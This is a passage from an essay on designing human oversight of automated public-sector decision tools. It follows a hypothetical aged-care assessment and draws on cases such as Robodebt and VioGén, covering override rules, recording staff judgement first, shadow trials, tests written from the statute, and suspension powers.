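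A mixture seems best for home care. The delegate could change a level for up to eight weeks on her own, with a recorded reason. A longer change would need a second approver, and a reviewer would settle any disagreement between the two. Urgent help would arrive quickly, and the most expensive changes would get the closest checks. This is a reasoned guess that no trial has tested.

If the statute ties the level to the points total, the agency needs an amendment before anyone can set a different level. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises officials who request a power to substitute decisions to consider whether the substituted decision is open to merits review, in which a tribunal decides afresh. Without that review, an override that gave Mrs Hale some of what she needed could remove her chance to appeal for the rest.

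An override won't help much if the agency punishes staff for using it. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A delegate whose manager counts savings will probably notice levels that are too high more readily than levels that are too low.

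### Making "yes" as much work as "no"

Officials using the Home Office's immigration tool had to give a reason only when they disagreed with it. That makes accepting a recommendation the easier choice for a busy official, whether or not it is right.

The agency could require staff to write a short reason every time. If each reason took two minutes, 1,000 levels a month would take about 33 hours, mostly spent on cases where nobody disagrees, and staff would soon paste in the same sentence.

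It would be better if staff recorded their own level before the software showed them the tool's. If the two match, one click issues the level. If they differ, the delegate writes a sentence whichever level she chooses, so choosing the tool's level saves her no time. If the two differed in 150 of the 1,000 cases, the writing would take five hours a month, on top of the time staff need to form their own view.

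For work that isn't urgent, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that people record their own judgement before they see the system's suggestion. This gives them something to compare the suggestion with. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

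Recording an official's own view before they see a tool's recommendation makes high agreement easier to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have agreed with the recommendations or stopped thinking about them. If they had recorded their own view first, the auditors could have seen how often officers changed it after seeing the recommendation.

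Staff can still get round a requirement to record their own judgement before seeing the tool's result. After a few dozen cases, an assessor can predict the result of a points table and enter it as her own view to avoid writing a sentence explaining a difference. If her first judgements match the tool almost perfectly, someone should compare a few of her cases with a fresh assessment before taking the match as a sign that she or the tool is doing well.

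### What caseworkers need to know about a result

*Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) describes a British council that used a tool to rate applicants as low or high risk. The supplier treated the reasons for the ratings as confidential, so the council couldn't accept the ratings with any confidence. Staff who can't see why a tool gave each rating can only trust all the ratings or none.

An assessor needs to know which answers produced the level and what would change it. A points table shows both exactly. With a complex learned model, separate software has to estimate how much each input mattered, and the EDPS warns that such estimates can't fully replace a model that people can read. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) report that a contractor working for a city police force cut a model from 18,000 variables to eight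 so that people could see how it worked.

The wording of a tool's results also affects whether people understand them. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that his department's tool for predicting car accidents looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers because nearly every prediction was "no accident", but only about 20% of its accident warnings were right. People understood the result when it was worded as a one in five chance of an accident at this place tomorrow.

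Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. The EDPS describes one in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In another study it cites, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right. These results may mean that an explanation helps when it contains something the reader can check. The assessor can easily compare "Cooking: 0 points, because a relative does it" with what they heard in Mrs Hale's kitchen.

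The most useful line in an explanation may be the one that tells staff what the tool ignores. Explanations usually cover how a system normally works, but staff most need help with unusual cases. Under the final Dutch guidance of July 2025, the person who reviews a result should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), based on long observation in a child-welfare agency, similarly recommends tools that leave practitioners room for value judgements. Neither source tested a redesigned screen.

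A good explanation also makes input shaping easier. An assessor who learns that two more points would give level 4 knows how far to adjust the answers to reach it. The software can make this harder by locking the answers before it shows the result and logging any later change. An explanation that says only that the tool "considered a range of factors" is an empty formality.

### Rules that outsiders can run

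*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples that people can easily understand. It also recommends that agencies state which types of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning. People could then find out that a tool exists, but not whether it calculated their scores correctly.

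For outsiders to check a decision, the agency has to publish its rules in a form they can run, with the dates on which each version applied. It should also publish some invented applicants and the result each should get. An advocate could then enter a real applicant's answers and compare the result with the decision letter. A mismatch would mean that the letter, the published rules or the live software is wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that publishing rules doesn't prove that the code follows them, and suggests giving outsiders access to a test version of the system.

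It is still unclear whether outsiders can reproduce the results of Australia's aged care tool. The department could settle this cheaply by giving three universities the details of 50 invented people and comparing their results with the tool's.

The usual objection to publishing the rules is that applicants will learn what to say. This risk is modest when an assessor visits the person at home. It is larger in fraud detection, where an agency might reasonably show the rules only to an auditor. But agencies can overuse this argument. According to Dent, only one of the 55 British systems on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had a high level of transparency.

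### A trial in which the results don't count

During a trial period, the tool computes a result for each real case, but staff decide as before without seeing it. Independent assessors then visit a sample of the same people, and the agency compares the tool's levels with the assessors'. If staff saw the results, they might adjust their decisions to match, making the tool look better than it is.

Trials sometimes stop bad tools. Dent reports that Hackney Council in London ended a pilot to identify families at risk because the information wasn't good enough and local people objected to how the council handled privacy. West Midlands Police stopped trialling a tool that predicted violent crime, partly over doubts about its data. By contrast, Britain's welfare department ran a tool that flagged housing benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and two-thirds of the flagged claims were genuine. The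 department spent millions on investigations that saved nothing. Checking a sample of a few hundred claims would probably have revealed the problem.

A trial is evidence only about the version it tested. EconoTimes reports, for example, that the live trials of Australia's aged care tool tested an earlier version under earlier legislation.

Trialling a tool alongside the existing process costs money and delays the expected savings. Ministers may also have already announced a launch date, which makes the trial a formality. The agency can guard against this by publishing, before the trial, the error rate above which it won't launch the tool. Even a fair trial can't show how staff will behave once the results count, because nobody has a reason to adjust an answer that has no effect, so the agency should repeat the comparison a few months after launch.

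### Tests that begin with the Act

Australia's employment department tested its software against its own business rules, and so missed a change in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that tests start from the legislation, that each rule cite the section it comes from, and that the policy owner lead tests with known outcomes. For Mrs Hale's tool, they might look like this:

| Words in the statute | Test case | The software passes if |
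|---|---|---|
| "The level is the one that corresponds to the points total" | 22 points | It returns level 3 |
| "The delegate may approve a higher level where circumstances warrant it" | 22 points, and a carer about to leave | It waits for the delegate and lets her enter level 4 |
| "The agency must give written reasons" | Any applicant | No letter goes out without them |

The second test has no correct level. Where the law says "may", the software passes by stopping for a person.

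A test like that would have failed the job seekers' system on 8 April 2022, when an amendment changed "must" to "may". But someone would have had to write the test, and the department believed that the amendment changed nothing. The decision to review a test therefore can't depend on anyone's opinion of an amendment. If Parliament changes a word in a section, every test linked to that section should reopen until a lawyer has signed it off again. The International Ombudsman Institute reports that, after this failure, the Ombudsman told all agencies to keep testing their systems for lawfulness. The case is a good argument for these tests, but it doesn't prove that they would catch most errors.

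Testing an automated system against the statute takes lawyers' time, which is expensive, and works better for coded rules than for learned models. An agency can test that a learned model stops where the law requires a person to decide and never uses a forbidden input, but no statute specifies what the model's weights should be. If the team that misread the statute also writes the tests, the tests will repeat the misreading and fail to catch it, so a lawyer from outside the project should write at least some of them.

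### Staff reports that somebody must answer

Colleen Taylor had people she could tell about Robodebt, but none of them had a duty to check whether she was right and reply to her.

A better channel would send Taylor's report to a small team outside her chain of command. The team would conceal her name from her managers and have, say, ten working days to tell her what it had checked. If it missed the deadline, or if Taylor disputed the answer, the report would go to the head of internal audit. The agency would publish how many reports it received and how many led to a change.

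A channel for staff to raise concerns about an automated system is useless if the team responsible can simply reply that "the system is working as designed". The team should have to cite the section of the Act that permits what the staff member has described. It could not have done so for Robodebt's income averaging, because no section permitted it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide says staff should be able to explain an automated decision or refer the customer elsewhere, and agencies should monitor complaints. It also says that an agency that can't fix an error at once should warn officers and tell them how to work around it. These recommendations are advice rather than test results.

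Many reports will be mistaken or will really be complaints about policy. Answering them takes time, but the agency can still learn from a mistaken report what its staff don't understand.

### An owner with an off switch

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel wants the law to name a person as responsible for automated decisions. That person is usually a minister or the head of a department, who has the authority to stop a tool but may not hear about a problem for months.

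The agency therefore also needs an owner closer to the work, whose name staff know and who can suspend the tool without asking permission. The agency should set out in writing what triggers a suspension, such as legal advice that a result may be unlawful. The owner should also be able to stop one part of the tool and leave the rest running. For example, if Mrs Hale's agency doubts its rule for lowering care levels, it can freeze reductions and continue approving new care.

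An agency needs staff who can do the work while the software is off. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends keeping trained officers who can decide cases by hand and explain the results, and planning before launch how to correct mass errors. Those officers will lose the skill if they never use it, so they should decide a few real cases by hand every month. The agency should also test the off switch, since one of the employment department's pauses failed to stop some cancellations.

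Suspending an automated system causes backlogs, and an owner whose performance review depends on the system's savings will hesitate to do it. Advisers cannot make up for that hesitation if they have no power over the system. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

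### Learning from overrides

If delegates keep correcting the same mistake, the agency should fix the tool. Each month, a reviewer can group the overrides by reason and check whether one of the tool's rules is causing those that recur.

A reviewer needs a sample of accepted results as well as the log of staff overrides, because the log leaves out errors that nobody caught. Retraining a model on those overrides could teach it the staff's prejudices. If the agency uses the log to rank staff, they will override less and the log will become less reliable.

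### Mrs Hale's level, second time round

Imagine that the agency has made these changes, and that the statute lets a delegate approve a higher level where circumstances warrant it. Mrs Hale's assessor visits in April, fills in the answers and locks them. She enters her own view, level 4, which pays for ten hours a week. Then the tablet shows her this:

| On the screen | Mrs Hale |
|---|---|
| Tool's result | Level 3, with 22 points (level 3 covers 18 to 23) |
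| Counted most | Dressing, 4 points; washing, 4 points |
| Counted for nothing | Cooking, because a relative does it |
| What would change the result | 2 more points would give level 4 |
| What the tool ignores | Anything expected to change after today |
| Circumstances to report | A list that includes "family help about to end" |
| Next step | "Recommend level 3" or "Recommend another level", in the same size and colour |

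Because the two levels differ, she has to give a reason whichever she chooses. She ticks "family help about to end", recommends level 4 and writes: "Daughter cooks every evening and moves abroad on 12 May. Both told me at the visit. No other relative nearby."

The delegate reads this and approves level 4 from 12 May. Her approval alone can last only eight weeks, so a second delegate reviews the answers and the note without seeing the proposed level. He also chooses level 4, which makes the change permanent. Mrs Hale's letter gives both levels, explains why the first delegate departed from the tool's level and tells her how to seek review. The first delegate can also explain the decision to a tribunal if asked.

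In early May the reviewer goes through April's 1,000 decisions. Assessors ticked "family help about to end" in 40 of them. Delegates raised the level in 18 and left it alone in 22. Independent assessors then see all 40 people:

| | Needed a higher level | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate raised it (18) | 17 | 1 |
| Delegate left it (22) | 13 | 9 |

The overrides were nearly all correct, but anyone checking only the log would not have found the 13 people whom delegates missed. The independent assessors also saw 100 of the other 960 people and found two whose carers were about to leave, although nobody had ticked the box. That suggests about 20 such people in the whole month, but two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

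The policy team drafts a new question on whether any help from a relative will end within three months. If so, the tool will count the tasks the relative helps with as unmet from the date the help stops. A lawyer checks the wording against the statute, and the team reruns every test. It then applies the rule to April's 40 cases. The rule raises 33 levels, 29 of the 30 that needed it and four that didn't. The new rule alone gets five of the 40 cases wrong, compared with 14 when delegates used the old rule.

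The new rule will also cost more, since 33 people would have got a higher level instead of 18. The owner takes that figure to the budget holder, who agrees. The agency runs the new rule for a month without letting it affect decisions, then publishes it and puts it into service. The 13 people whom delegates missed get a corrected level without having to appeal.

In August an assessor visits a man whose neighbour has cooked for him for years and is about to move away. The new question mentions only relatives, so the tool returns level 3, which the delegate overrides.
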